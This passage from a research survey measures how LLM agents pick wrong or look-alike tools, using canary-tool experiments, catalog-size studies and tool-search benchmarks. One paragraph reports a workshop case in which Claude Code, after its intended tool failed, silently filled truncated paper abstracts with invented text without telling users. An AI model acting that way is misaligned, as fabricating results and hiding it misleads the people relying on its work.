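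For each failed task, a language model chose one main cause from a list of eleven. "Wrong tool" meant that the agent picked a tool that could not answer part of the task although a correct one was available. Across 20 models, this was the main cause of 9.0% of failures. Multiplying by each model's failure rate gives a rough share of all tasks:

| Model | Tasks failed | Failures put down to a wrong tool | Implied share of all tasks |
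|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 24.7% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Muse Spark | 17.8% | 8.9% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 21.8% | 11.2% | 2.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.6% | 14.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.8% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| All 20 models | 34.6% | 9.0% | 3.1% |

The true rate of wrong substitutions could be higher or lower than the figures in the last column. The diagnosis excluded tasks that passed, even if the agent had used a wrong tool along the way. But it also included wrong picks that would have been easy to spot from the result. Bandi and colleagues give the example of an agent that searches Wikipedia for a fact found only in a private Airtable database. Such a search would probably turn up nothing relevant.

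There is some reason to doubt the low shares for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Only one other model, GLM-5.1, was below 6% (at 3.4%), and the diagnosing model attributed just 3.6% to 3.8% of these three models' failures to early stopping, compared with at least 11.0% for every other model. Bandi and colleagues take this as a sign that newer agents persist longer and fail later in the task. That may be right, but a change in how the diagnosing model labelled their runs could also explain why three models from three developers look alike.

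### The canary-tool experiment

In *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) controlled exactly which wrong tools an agent saw. They started with 12 working tools on five servers covering weather, arithmetic, files, search and databases. They made six flawed copies of each tool, called canary tools, 72 in total. Each copy differs from the original in one main respect, so a call to it indicates what the agent overlooked.

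| Type | Flaw | A run in which the agent chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic decoy | A reworded copy that returns cached data, as its description states | Asked for the latest dollar–yen rate, GPT-4.1 called `find_online` |
| Temporal decoy | Carries an outdated date or version | Asked for the latest climate-summit news, Llama 3.1 8B called `news_search_2023` |
| Granularity trap | Works for one fixed case only | Asked for a five-day forecast for Mumbai, Claude Opus 4.8 called `get_forecast_mumbai` |
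| Parameter trap | Requires an input the agent does not have | Asked for the weather in Delhi, Llama 3.1 8B called `get_weather_v2`, which needs an access key |
| Prerequisite blindness | Needs a login that the description omits | Asked to read a local file, GPT-4.1 called `private_read_file` |
| Capability mirage | Boasts of powers the task does not need | Asked to convert 5 miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 called `advanced_convert_units` |

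The study tested eight models on 120 tasks, split equally among easy, medium and hard. Each model did every task without canaries, with the canary types assigned to that task, and with all six types at once. Repeating each setup three times, with the tools in different orders, gave 8,640 runs in total.

The main measure is the canary susceptibility rate, the average share of calls within a task that went to a canary. For $N$ tasks, where $c_i$ of the $n_i$ calls in task $i$ went to canaries:

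$\text{CSR} = \dfrac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\dfrac{c_i}{n_i}$

The susceptibility rate was necessarily 0 without canaries. With the assigned types, it ranged from 0.010 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.378 for Llama 3.1 8B. The table also shows the share of runs with at least one canary call, calculated from the study's counts. For Opus 4.8, this share is three times the susceptibility rate.

| Model | Susceptibility rate | Runs with at least one canary call | Of those, runs that later used a correct tool | Task success |
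|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.010 | 3.1% | 82% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.034 | 9.4% | 68% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.041 | 6.9% | 36% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.049 | 11.4% | 63% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.178 | 30.6% | 55% | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.291 | 40.0% | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.311 | 43.1% | 34% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.378 | 45.0% | 18% | 23% |

Anand and Chattaraj conclude that a model's position in its developer's range poorly predicts how well it chooses tools. GPT-5.2, which they class as a frontier model, did much worse than the mid-tier Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The evidence within a single developer's range is weaker. Opus beat Sonnet and GPT-5.2 beat GPT-4.1, as expected, but Flash did slightly better than Pro with the assigned types, within the margin of error, and clearly better with all six types present (0.013 against 0.077).

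Presenting all six types at once lowered the rate for five of the six commercial models, possibly because the extra options made them read the descriptions more carefully. Qwen3-8B's rate instead rose from 0.291 to 0.715, as it called canaries repeatedly.

Strong models may have avoided the canaries by spotting stock phrases such as "research-grade". To check this, the researchers toned down the wording of three types and ran another 2,880 tests. The average rate for the three frontier models (Opus 4.8, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) fell only slightly, from 0.079 to 0.075, which is reassuring but not conclusive. A boast makes a capability mirage both easier to spot and more attractive, and removing it reduced GPT-4.1's use of mirages from 57.9% to 49.2% of the tasks that offered one. Because mirages account for so many of the canary calls, a drop in mirage calls could hide a rise in calls to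 semantic decoys.

### What the canaries returned

A call to a canary is a bad choice by the study's standard, but it is a wrong substitution only if the agent received a believable result that answered a different question. The six types of canary differ greatly in this respect. The rates here are shares of the tasks that offered each type, with an average for the six commercial models.

| Type | Commercial models | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Likely result of a call |
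|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability mirage | 21.6% | 19.7% | 28.4% | Not reported |
| Prerequisite blindness | 9.4% | 20.9% | 18.1% | Login error |
| Granularity trap | 2.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% | A result for one fixed case |
| Semantic decoy | 2.1% | 14.4% | 11.7% | Cached, possibly stale data |
| Temporal decoy | 0.9% | 25.5% | 16.7% | Old data |
| Parameter trap | 0.8% | 24.5% | 29.2% | Error for lack of a key |

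Parameter traps and prerequisite blindness lead to visible errors, so they don't count as plausible but wrong substitutions. The granularity, semantic and temporal types come closest, and the commercial models chose them in 0.9% to 2.7% of the tasks that offered them.

Even some of these picks may have been harmless. Claude Opus 4.8 used a Mumbai forecast tool for a question about Mumbai. If that tool covers the five days the user asked about, it is equivalent to the general one for this request, and the study has counted a correct choice as an error. Similarly, cached data is a problem for an exchange rate but not for converting miles to kilometres. However, the rate for natural look-alikes could be higher than 1% to 3%, because a semantic decoy's description includes its flaw, whereas Hasan and colleagues found that most real tools' descriptions don't adequately cover their limitations.

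Capability mirages were the most common trap, and they are the hardest to interpret because Anand and Chattaraj do not report what the chosen tools returned. If `advanced_convert_units` gave 8.05 kilometres for 5 miles, picking it did the user no harm. GPT-4.1 also raised the 21.6% average considerably, since the other five commercial models averaged about 14%.

An agent that uses a tool with more access than the task needs may return the right answer but expose more data than it should. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* reports rates of such tool use ranging from 1.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 38.4% for Qwen3.5-397B. These rates can vary widely between setups. Llama 3.1 8B scored 12.9% in this study but 55.9% on the same measure in the original benchmark, which used a different setup.

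The recovery figures have a similar problem. A run counted as recovered if the agent called a correct tool at any point after the canary. The error message from a parameter trap prompts the agent to try something else, but a believable result does not, and the study does not report recovery separately for each type. In a task with several steps, the later correct call might also belong to a different step. So the 82% recovery rate for Opus 4.8, which is based on only 11 runs, is weak evidence of how often it would notice a wrong substitution.

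Runs that recovered succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 16% for the rest. These figures pool all eight models. The stronger models recover more often and complete more tasks, so recovery probably explains only part of the gap.

The same caution applies to the correlation of −0.34 between canary calls and task success. Comparing each model's results with and without the assigned canaries gives better evidence. Adding them reduced task success by 11 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 10 for Llama 3.1 8B, and had no measurable effect on the two Claude models.

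All the tools returned invented data, so the judge could check whether the agent had completed the steps but not whether its facts were correct. An agent that confidently reported a stale exchange rate might have passed. The damage the study measured may therefore come largely from errors and dead ends, and how wrong substitutions affect the accuracy of answers remains unknown. The tasks were also templated and written by one person, for a catalog of only 12 real tools. The results are rates per opportunity, so they describe what models do when a look-alike is present but not how often real catalogs contain one.

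### Newer models and ordinary use

The newest models in the canary and MCP-Atlas experiments are older than those in use in December 2026, and results for later models are little evidence of how often they confuse similar tools. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) tested 14 models on 309 tasks from BFCL v4. With ordinary tool calls, Claude Sonnet 5 got 84.5% right, Claude Opus 4.8 got 84.8%, and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 86.4%. These scores cover every kind of mistake, and Afsar's counts suggest that BFCL rarely offers two similar tools in the same task. Grading errors may also be making the models' scores more alike. Experts rejected 20% of the BFCL verdicts they reviewed, a larger share than the roughly 15% of tasks these models failed.

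Records of agents at work would give a more natural error rate, but researchers usually find mistakes in them by looking for visible failures. *StateMirror* (2026) examined runs by coding agents and confirmed 9,595 faulty tool calls, of which 4,715 failed when run and 4,880 were rejected by the controlling program. A call that succeeded but returned the wrong information could not have been counted in either group. Bug reports have the same bias, because people can report only what they notice. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), tool misuse accounts for 20% of 771 failures in one category of problems reported on GitHub, but nobody knows how many calls went well.

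Human reviewers can find less obvious errors. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had experts mark 841 errors in 148 agent runs, with "tool selection error" as one of the categories. That category covers more than choosing between near-identical tools. In one example, an agent said it would call a search assistant but only printed the request. The runs used o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the researchers added constraints to some of them to provoke errors.

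*Agents for Everyone* (Carbon, Moxon and colleagues, 2026) describes a training workshop in April 2026 where biologists were asked to fetch the abstracts of scientific papers with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Many participants noticed that the abstracts looked plausible but were not the real ones. The logs showed that when the intended tool failed to connect, as it sometimes did, the agent switched to another source that cut the text short, then filled the gaps itself without telling the user. This was not a wrong substitution in the strict sense, because the model invented the false text. But every call to the second source appeared to work, and only people who knew the papers could see the problem.

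The largest source of raw data is *AgentLogs* (2026), a collection of sessions on GitHub with 28,487,431 tool calls made between May 2025 and September 2026. Nearly all come from one product, the Copilot cloud agent, and are mostly software work such as editing files and running commands. To calculate a rate of wrong substitutions from logs like these, someone would have to identify the tasks in which the agent could see near-identical tools and judge whether its choice fitted the request.

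If the true rate were about 1%, reviewers would need to read roughly 9,500 such tasks to estimate it to within 0.2 percentage points. The experts in the benchmark audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues averaged 10.8 minutes per run, so at their pace this would take about 1,700 hours.

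## Adding more tools compared with adding more similar tools

Adding tools to a catalog gives an agent more to read and makes it more likely that one of them closely resembles the right tool. Similar tools appear to cause most of the loss in accuracy. In the clearest comparison, four unrelated tools beside the right one barely changed how often a model chose correctly, while four similar tools lowered the rate from 94.5% to about 70%. Advice to keep an agent below a fixed number of tools therefore has weak support.

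### What changes as a catalog grows

Suppose a developer keeps adding tools to the agent with the inflation tools, and the model sees all of them. This has three effects:

- The context gets longer, which can make it harder for the model to find and use any one definition.
- The model has more candidates, so it has more ways to be wrong.
- It becomes more likely that at least one candidate is a close neighbour of the right tool.

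The chance of adding a close neighbour can rise quickly with the number of new tools. If each new tool independently had a 1% chance of being a close neighbour, the chance of at least one among $n$ new tools would be $1 - 0.99^n$, or about 10% for 10 tools and 63% for 100. In real catalogs, similar tools tend to arrive together because they come from the same server. While a new email server would add nothing similar to an inflation-rate tool, a second statistics server might add five similar tools at once.

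Adding random tools to the context produces all three effects together. To separate them, researchers can vary how similar the distractors are while keeping their number fixed, or enlarge the catalog behind a search step that always shows the model the same small number of tools.

### A simple model of the choice

A small mathematical model helps show why similarity can matter so much more than number. It is an illustration with invented values, not a fit to any data. Suppose the language model gives every tool a score for how well it suits the request, and picks each tool with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. If $g_i$ is the gap between the right tool's score and that of competitor $i$, then

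$P(\text{correct}) = \dfrac{1}{1 + \sum_i e^{-g_i}}$

| Competitors | Sum of $e^{-g_i}$ | P(correct) |
|---|---|---|
| One close neighbour, gap 3 | 0.050 | 0.95 |
| Five close neighbours, gap 3 | 0.249 | 0.80 |
| 100 unrelated tools, gap 10 | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| 100 unrelated tools, gap 5 | 0.674 | 0.60 |

With a gap of 10, it takes about 1,100 unrelated tools to do as much harm as one neighbour with a gap of 3.

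The last row shows how the reassuring result for unrelated tools could fail. The formula treats the gaps as fixed, but a very long context may shrink them all. If the gap for unrelated tools fell from 10 to 5, a hundred of them would do more damage than five close neighbours.

Tool order can also change the gaps. In *LongFuncEval*, Kate, Pedapati and colleagues (2025) moved the right tool to different places in a list of roughly 740, and GPT-4o's accuracy on simple requests ranged from 74% to 83%. Faghih and colleagues showed that the wording of a description can change the gaps too.

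Finally, adding a competitor sometimes raises the chance of a correct choice, which is impossible in this formula. Most of the commercial models in the canary experiment fell for fewer canaries when more types were present. *CreativityBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find new uses for physical objects, has a similar result. Performance dropped steadily as the number of dissimilar objects grew, but with similar objects it dropped and then partly recovered. One possible reason is that similar objects draw attention to the property the task needs.

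### The same number of tools, with different similarity

*Mem2ActBench* (2026) has the clearest comparison. It is a benchmark of 400 requests that depend on things the user said in earlier conversations. In one test, Shen, Li and colleagues gave the model one, two or five candidate tools, always including the right one. The others were either random tools from the library or the tools most similar to the right one.

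| Candidates | Correct choices, random distractors | Correct choices, similar distractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| 2 | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| 5 | 93.5% | 69.75% |

Shen and colleagues don't say which model produced these figures. It was presumably one of the Qwen2.5-Instruct models they used, which date from 2024 and have 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters.

The random column varies by about four requests in 400, which could easily be chance. The model failed on 5.5% of requests even when it had no other tool to choose, so competition between tools can't explain those failures.

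The first similar distractor lowered accuracy by 16.5 percentage points, and the next three together lowered it by only another 8.25. If we treat 94.5% as the ceiling and apply the choice formula, the nearest distractor has a gap of about 1.6 and the other three have gaps of about 3.0 each. If all four had been as close as the nearest, accuracy would have been about 51%. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it suggests that the nearest distractor matters most.

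Some of the choices counted as wrong may have been right. *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* (2026), a study of tool selection for robots, notes that a distractor chosen for its similarity to the correct tool may also be able to do the task, and it keeps only similar tools that cannot run in the current situation. Shen and colleagues mention no comparable filter, and they draw on BFCL, where Afsar found many near-duplicate tools in different tasks. These near-duplicates become competitors when the tools from those tasks are pooled.

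Nobody ran the chosen tools either, so the 30% of requests that went wrong can't be read as a rate of wrong substitutions. Shen and colleagues give searching and booking as an example of similar functions. Booking something instead of searching for it would be a serious mistake, but the result would look different from a list of search results.

Similar tools also seemed to make the model worse at filling in parameters, even when it chose the right tool. Its score for this was 29.9 with no distractors, 28.3 with four random ones and 22.6 with four similar ones. Each score includes only the requests where the model chose correctly, so the three cover slightly different sets of requests.

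### A larger library with the same short list

In *Beyond Static Tools*, Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) enlarged the tool library but kept the number of tools visible to the agent small. Their method, Test-Time Tool Evolution, has an agent write small Python functions while it solves scientific problems and save them for later use. They tested libraries of 100, 250 and 500 functions. A search step retrieved the three most relevant functions each time, so the context barely grew with the library.

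The search used either the whole question or the sub-questions the agent had split it into. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers, as a simple average over chemistry, mathematics, physics and materials science.

| Model | Search text | No tools | 100 functions | 250 functions | 500 functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Question | 52.8 | 58.8 | 58.6 | 60.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Sub-questions | 52.8 | 61.6 | 59.5 | 60.3 |
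| GPT-4o | Question | 40.4 | 52.4 | 51.4 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o | Sub-questions | 40.4 | 59.0 | 55.5 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Question | 22.9 | 31.3 | 27.8 | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sub-questions | 22.9 | 36.4 | 33.7 | 33.3 |

Scores fell between 100 and 500 functions in 18 of the 24 combinations of model, subject and search method, and rose in the other 6. On average, they fell by 2.1 percentage points. The largest drop was for Qwen2.5-7B on materials science when searching with the whole question, from 35.8% with 100 functions to 24.0% with 500, which is below the 30.1% it scored without any tools.

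Lu and colleagues call this "tool overload" and propose two causes. As the library grows, more functions lie close to the right one in the embedding space, and they can push it out of the three that the search retrieves. Even if the search retrieves the right function, the model still has to distinguish it from similar ones. A typical wrong substitution would be choosing the wrong one of two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions.

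This explanation is reasonable but untested. The scores cover only final answers, so they don't show how often the search missed the right function or how often the model passed it over. A larger library should also help by covering more problems, so the scores combine that benefit with any harm from the added functions. The system also didn't save functions whose cosine similarity to an existing one was above 0.8, so growth might do more harm in a library without that rule.

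### Earlier tests with longer lists

Several experiments from 2025 suggested that long tool lists were a severe problem, but they used models that are now old. Kate and colleagues filled the context with randomly chosen BFCL functions, from about 49 tools (8,000 tokens) to 741 tools (120,000 tokens). GPT-4o's accuracy on simple requests ranged from 94% down to about 75%, depending on the length of the list and the position of the right tool. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 93% to 22%, and Mistral Large fell from 94% to zero.

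Much of this decline was unrelated to similar tools. As the lists grew, many models wrote badly formatted calls. With the longest list, Mistral Large sometimes answered in prose, and once called `prime_factors` when the tool's name was `get_prime_factors`. A program would reject such calls, so these errors are visible. Context length also grew with the number of tools, and a random draw of 741 BFCL functions probably included some similar ones. The experiment does show that one model can handle a list that another cannot.

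Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, instead added a few related tools to short lists. They had one language model write variations on 200 BFCL requests and another write tools to fulfil them, then removed tools that duplicated the original. The average list grew from 2.7 tools to 5.6.

All nine models became somewhat less accurate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 91.5% to 89.0%, and the much smaller Granite 3.1 8B fell from 94.5% to 87.0%. Calls to a wrong function made up 23% to 56% of the new failures, depending on the model. Multiplying each model's share by its drop in accuracy gives an estimate of how often these calls occurred as new failures, roughly 0.3% to 4% of requests. The other new failures included using wrong arguments and making two calls when one was needed.

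Even these may include acceptable choices. When asked for Manchester United's Premier League ranking, one agent called a function that returns the whole league table instead of one that returns a single club's position. The test counted this as an error, although the table includes the club's position.

In the most extreme test, Gan and Sun (2025, *RAG-MCP*) gave a model they identify as qwen-max-0125 a set of 20 web-search tasks and between 1 and 11,100 candidate MCP servers, only one of which was supposed to be suitable. They report success rates above 90% at positions below 30, mixed results from 31 to 70, and mostly failures beyond about 100.

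The evidence for this apparent threshold is poor. The results appear as a map of successes and failures by position, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the list's length from the effect of the right server's place in it. Gan and Sun drew from a registry of a little over 4,400 servers and don't explain how they made lists of 11,100. A large random draw from public servers would also very likely include other web-search servers that could do the job.

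### Is there a safe number of tools?

In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating these tests on a stronger model. They pooled 370 BFCL functions, ranked them by how well their words matched each of 120 requests, and made Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose exactly one from the top of the ranking. When the model saw the top five and they included the right tool, it chose correctly 87.1% of the time. With shorter lists, averaging 2.2 tools, the figure was 93.1%.

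Part of that difference is an artefact, because the shorter lists more often left out the right tool on harder requests, and those requests then dropped out of the calculation. If the five-tool lists had been scored on the same mix of easier and harder requests as the shorter lists, their accuracy would have been about 89.6%, so the difference in mix accounts for about 2.5 of the 6 points. The five-tool lists also led to more correct choices overall (73.3% of all requests, against 71.7%) because they contained the right tool more often.

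Within the five-tool lists, Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly on 94.9% of requests where the right tool ranked first, but on only 60.9% of the 23 requests where it ranked second to fifth. A lower rank meant that at least one other tool's text matched the user's words better. Accuracy differed by 34 points between the two groups, although the model and the number of tools were the same.

The 60.9% figure probably overstates the problem. The pool contained functions such as `calc_area_triangle` and `calculate_triangle_area`, and the test accepted only one answer. Repantis and colleagues also didn't run the calls, so some choices marked wrong could have returned what the user needed.

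No comparable test seems to exist for the models in use in December 2026. Ghoshal and colleagues found that GPT-5 did somewhat worse with 1,000 tools than with 500, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of adding similar tools from that of adding unrelated ones.

AI companies nevertheless publish rules of thumb. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Tool search tool* says Claude's choices get worse at 30 to 50 tools. Elsewhere, Anthropic recommends a search step for agents with 10 or more tools, partly to save tokens. OpenAI advises putting fewer than 10 functions in each group that a search can load. A copy of its guide *Function calling* recommends showing fewer than 20 functions at a time, but calls this "just a soft suggestion".

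The experiments don't support any of these numbers as a general limit, though they are reasonable cues to start testing, and a shorter list does save tokens. One similar tool was enough to lower the model's score in Mem2ActBench by 16.5 points, while GPT-4o still made correct calls for about three-quarters or more of simple requests with 741 tools. Task length also matters, since *ToolMATH* found that similar distractors did the most harm in long chains of calls.

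A developer would learn more by finding the tools most similar to each important one, and testing the agent on requests that only one of them can answer, than by counting tools. For the agent with the inflation tools, the test could be a few dozen questions about wages, rents and interest rates.

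## Shortlisting tools by search and by preconditions

A search step can shortlist tools for each request, which removes most of the unrelated ones. But it ranks tools by how well they match the request, so it tends to keep the look-alikes, and it sometimes drops the right tool. A newer method selects tools by what they need and what they produce. It raised task success from 83% to 99% in a small benchmark, but it can't distinguish the two inflation tools unless someone has written down how their results differ.

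### How a tool search works

Mudunuri, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models*, describe a typical system for MCP tools:

1. **Index.** The program asks each server for its tools. It joins each tool's name, description and parameters into one text, turns the text into an embedding and stores it.
2. **Query.** When a request arrives, the program turns it into an embedding too. Some systems first have a language model reword the request or split it into steps.
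3. **Score.** The program compares the request's embedding with every tool's. A keyword search compares words instead, usually with BM25, a formula that, like TF-IDF, gives rare words more weight.
4. **Cut.** It keeps the $k$ tools with the highest scores.
5. **Choose.** It puts those $k$ definitions into the model's context, and the model picks one and writes the call.

Two measures describe how well the first four steps work. *CoHyDE*, a 2026 paper on training tool search, gives the standard definitions. If $T^*$ is the set of right tools for a request and $T_k$ is the shortlist, the hit rate at $k$ is the share of requests for which $T_k$ contains at least one right tool. Recall at $k$ is the share of the right tools that made the list:

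$\text{recall@}k = \dfrac{|T_k \cap T^*|}{|T^*|}$

If a task needs four tools and a list of five contains three of them, the request counts as a hit and its recall is 0.75. Recall at 1 cannot exceed 0.25 for that task, even with a perfect search. For a request with only one right tool, hit rate and recall are the same.

### Being listed and being chosen

A model can't call a tool it doesn't see. If the program searches once and only one tool is right, then

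$P(\text{right call}) = P(\text{right tool listed}) \times P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{listed})$

Increasing $k$ never lowers the first factor, because the top ten tools include the top five. It usually lowers the second, because every extra tool is a possible competitor.

The experiment by Repantis and colleagues with Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows both effects. They ranked the BFCL functions by words, using BM25, and also with MiniLM, a small embedding model. The last figure in the table is the product of the two before it.

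| Search | $k$ | Right tool listed | Chosen if listed | Right call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| BM25 | 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |
| MiniLM | 1 | 77.5% | 100% | 77.5% |
| MiniLM | 5 | 97.5% | 84.6% | 82.5% |

The model had to choose exactly one tool, so with $k = 1$ it always chose correctly when the search returned the right tool. Lengthening the BM25 shortlist from one tool to five put the right tool on the list for 23 more of the 120 requests. With five tools, Sonnet chose a wrong one in 13 cases where the right one was listed, so it got 10 more requests right overall.

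A longer shortlist would probably not have helped. BM25's top 50 tools included the right one for 90.8% of requests, only 8 more requests than its top five did. To make as many right calls as it did with five tools, Sonnet would have had to choose correctly from the 50-tool lists 80.7% of the time.

When MiniLM shortlisted five tools, the shortlist missed the right tool for only 2.5% of requests, and the model picked a wrong tool from the shortlist for another 15%. So with better search, the main remaining problem in a catalog of this size is the model's choice among similar tools, although some of the tools counted as wrong were probably equivalent to the right one.

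### How similar tools crowd out the right one

Suppose a user asks the agent with the inflation tools whether wages kept up with consumer prices, and the search keeps the three highest-scoring tools. The headline tool scores 0.68. A thousand email and calendar tools scoring 0.2 don't affect the list. But if the core tool scores 0.71, a food-price tool 0.70 and a regional inflation tool 0.69, the headline tool comes fourth and the search doesn't pass it to the model. Lu and colleagues suggested that this kind of crowding was one reason larger scientific libraries did worse.

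*Too Many Tools, Too Much Confusion?* (2026) tests shortlisting by search. The researchers took the 100 UltraTool requests that need the most tools, at least four each, and mixed the right tools with extra ones. They then used the embedding model gte-Qwen2-1.5B to select the ten tools that best matched each request. With 50 random extras, recall was 0.890. With similar extras, it was 0.857 at the setting of 10, 0.632 at 30 and 0.597 at 50.

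The gap between 0.890 and 0.597 may exaggerate the effect of similarity. The paper describes the similar tools it added as the nearest neighbours of each right tool, so a setting of 50 could mean 200 or more added tools in total. If so, it is fairer to compare 50 random tools with the setting of 10, which would add around 40 similar ones, and that difference is only about three points. Either way, adding enough neighbours left about 40% of the right tools off a list of ten.

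Splitting the request into steps and searching for each separately raised recall at the hardest setting from 0.597 to 0.743. Part of this gain may come from longer lists, since the system kept five tools per step. Better descriptions helped more in another test, on all 1,000 UltraTool requests, where adding a fuller summary and sample questions to each tool's text raised recall in the top ten from 0.288 to 0.403.

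With the fuller texts, the number of tool pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 fell from 117 to 68, while the number at 0.70 or above rose from 2,886 to 5,008. The longer descriptions helped separate the closest tools but gave unrelated ones more in common.

### ToolRet and later results

*Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ToolRet, the best-known test of tool search. It has 7,615 requests and 43,215 tools, drawn from more than 30 existing datasets. The main score, nDCG@10, is higher when the right tools are nearer the top of the search results. If a request has only one right tool, the search scores 1 for ranking it first, 0.5 for third, 0.29 for tenth and 0 for anything lower. Published scores are the average multiplied by 100.

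The best embedding model, NV-Embed-v1, scored 33.8 from the request alone. With an added instruction describing what kind of tool to look for, gte-Qwen2-1.5B reached 46.0. This score overstates performance because GPT-4o saw the correct tools when it wrote the instructions. Shi and colleagues also found that poor search hurt the agent's work. When they replaced the official tools for one set of ToolBench tasks with tools found by the bge-large model, GPT-3.5's pass rate fell by 11.4 points to 50.6%.

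ToolRet accepts one answer per request, although its merged datasets contain many tools that do the same thing. Shi and colleagues defended this choice, arguing that a search should find the most suitable tool. In *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for equivalent tools by splitting 7,360 of the requests into steps, retrieving 20 candidates for each step and having GPT-4o-mini judge which could replace the original tool. Claude Sonnet 5 then checked whether the resulting combinations could do the whole task. The researchers found at least one alternative for 67.9% of the steps.

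The table gives nDCG@10, averaged over the benchmark's three categories.

| Search model | Original answer only | Equivalents accepted |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 39.4 | 45.4 |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B | 42.2 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 44.9 | 53.3 |
| Tool-Embed-4B | 52.0 | 57.1 |

These scores aren't comparable with the 33.8 from 2025, because the tools have fuller descriptions here and the requests seem to include the instructions. In the original study, gte-Qwen2 scored 29.0 without the instructions and 46.0 with them. The best model on the original answers scores about 6 points above that 46.0.

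Tool-Embed-4B is the only model in the table trained specifically for tool search. Its lead over Qwen3-Embedding-4B shrinks from 7.2 points to 3.8 when equivalent tools also count as correct, so nearly half of that lead came from matching the specific tool the benchmark labels as correct. For 14.5% of the requests that had equivalents, Qwen3-Embedding-4B appeared to fail only because it ranked an equivalent in the top ten but not the original tool.

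Accepting more answers can only raise a score, so the result depends on which answers the judges accept. GPT-4o-mini judged the tools from their documentation, and nobody ran them to check whether they gave the same answers. If it accepted a core inflation tool as a replacement for a headline inflation tool, the new score would count a wrong substitution as a success. The true figure for Tool-Embed-4B probably lies between 52.0 and 57.1.

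Searching more than once may help too. *ToolOmni* (2026) has an agent search up to four times per request and reports an average nDCG of 78.3 over more than 16,000 ToolBench functions. This score can't be compared with those for ToolRet, which is a different collection.

### Searching real MCP tools

Mo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LiveMCPBench*, tested agents that search a catalog of 527 working tools on 70 MCP servers. The agent writes a query and receives five tools, and it can search again at any point. The search compares the query with a description of each server and of each tool, then combines the two similarities:

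$\text{score} = (s_{\text{server}} \times s_{\text{tool}}) \times \max(s_{\text{server}}, s_{\text{tool}})$

The server part can help distinguish a Notion tool from a HackMD tool, but not the headline inflation tool from the core inflation tool, because those two are on the same server and so have the same $s_{\text{server}}$.

Mo and colleagues had human annotators assign a single cause to each failed run by Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Nearly half of the failures were retrieval errors, in which the agent wrote a reasonable query but the search missed a suitable tool. In one, the agent searched for a tool to convert a YouTube video to MP3, but the results left out a downloader that could "extract audio tracks". Judging by the success rates, the two models failed about 48 runs in total, so the finding is based on only a couple of dozen cases. The paper doesn't report how often the agent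 then used a similar tool and got a believable result.

Sonnet 4 completed 64.2% of the 95 tasks when each search returned one tool, and 78.9% when it returned either five or ten. The gain from one to five is probably real ($p = 0.02$). Vaghasiya and colleagues found that scores on this benchmark vary by several points from run to run, so ten tools may still be better than five.

Mudunuri and colleagues report much better search results on an easier catalog of 121 tools on five servers, using 140 requests. They used text-embedding-ada-002, an old OpenAI embedding model.

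| $k$ | Precision | Recall | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 31.5% | 85.0% |
| 3 | 57.6% | 59.6% | 97.1% |
| 5 | 42.1% | 72.5% | 97.1% |
| 10 | 26.5% | 90.6% | 98.6% |

Precision is the share of listed tools that are relevant. When the list contains one tool, precision and hit rate both measure how often that tool is relevant, so they must be equal. Here they correspond to 129 and 119 of the 140 requests, and they differ for all five servers, which casts doubt on the headline figure of 92.1%. Perhaps the two measures use different definitions of a relevant tool, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

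Recall is low at $k = 1$ because the average request has about three relevant tools. For the same reason, precision overstates how often the search finds the right tool, since a tool can be relevant to a request without being the one that answers it. File tools such as `read_file`, `write_file` and `copy_file` were among the hardest to tell apart. Mudunuri and colleagues conclude that shorter lists improve the model's choices, but they report results only for the search, not for which tools a model chose.

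### How many tools should the list contain?

A search that lists half the catalog will usually include the right tool, and so would a random draw half the time. Repantis and colleagues therefore compare the search with chance, using a measure called bits-over-random:

$\text{BoR} = \log_2\left(\dfrac{P_{\text{obs}}}{P_{\text{rand}}}\right)$

$P_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the list contains a right tool, and $P_{\text{rand}}$ is how often a random list of the same length would. With one right tool among $N$, $P_{\text{rand}} = k/N$. Each extra bit means the search is twice as good relative to chance. These are the values for the BM25 search over 370 functions:

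| $k$ | Listed by the search | Listed by chance | BoR |
|---|---|---|---|
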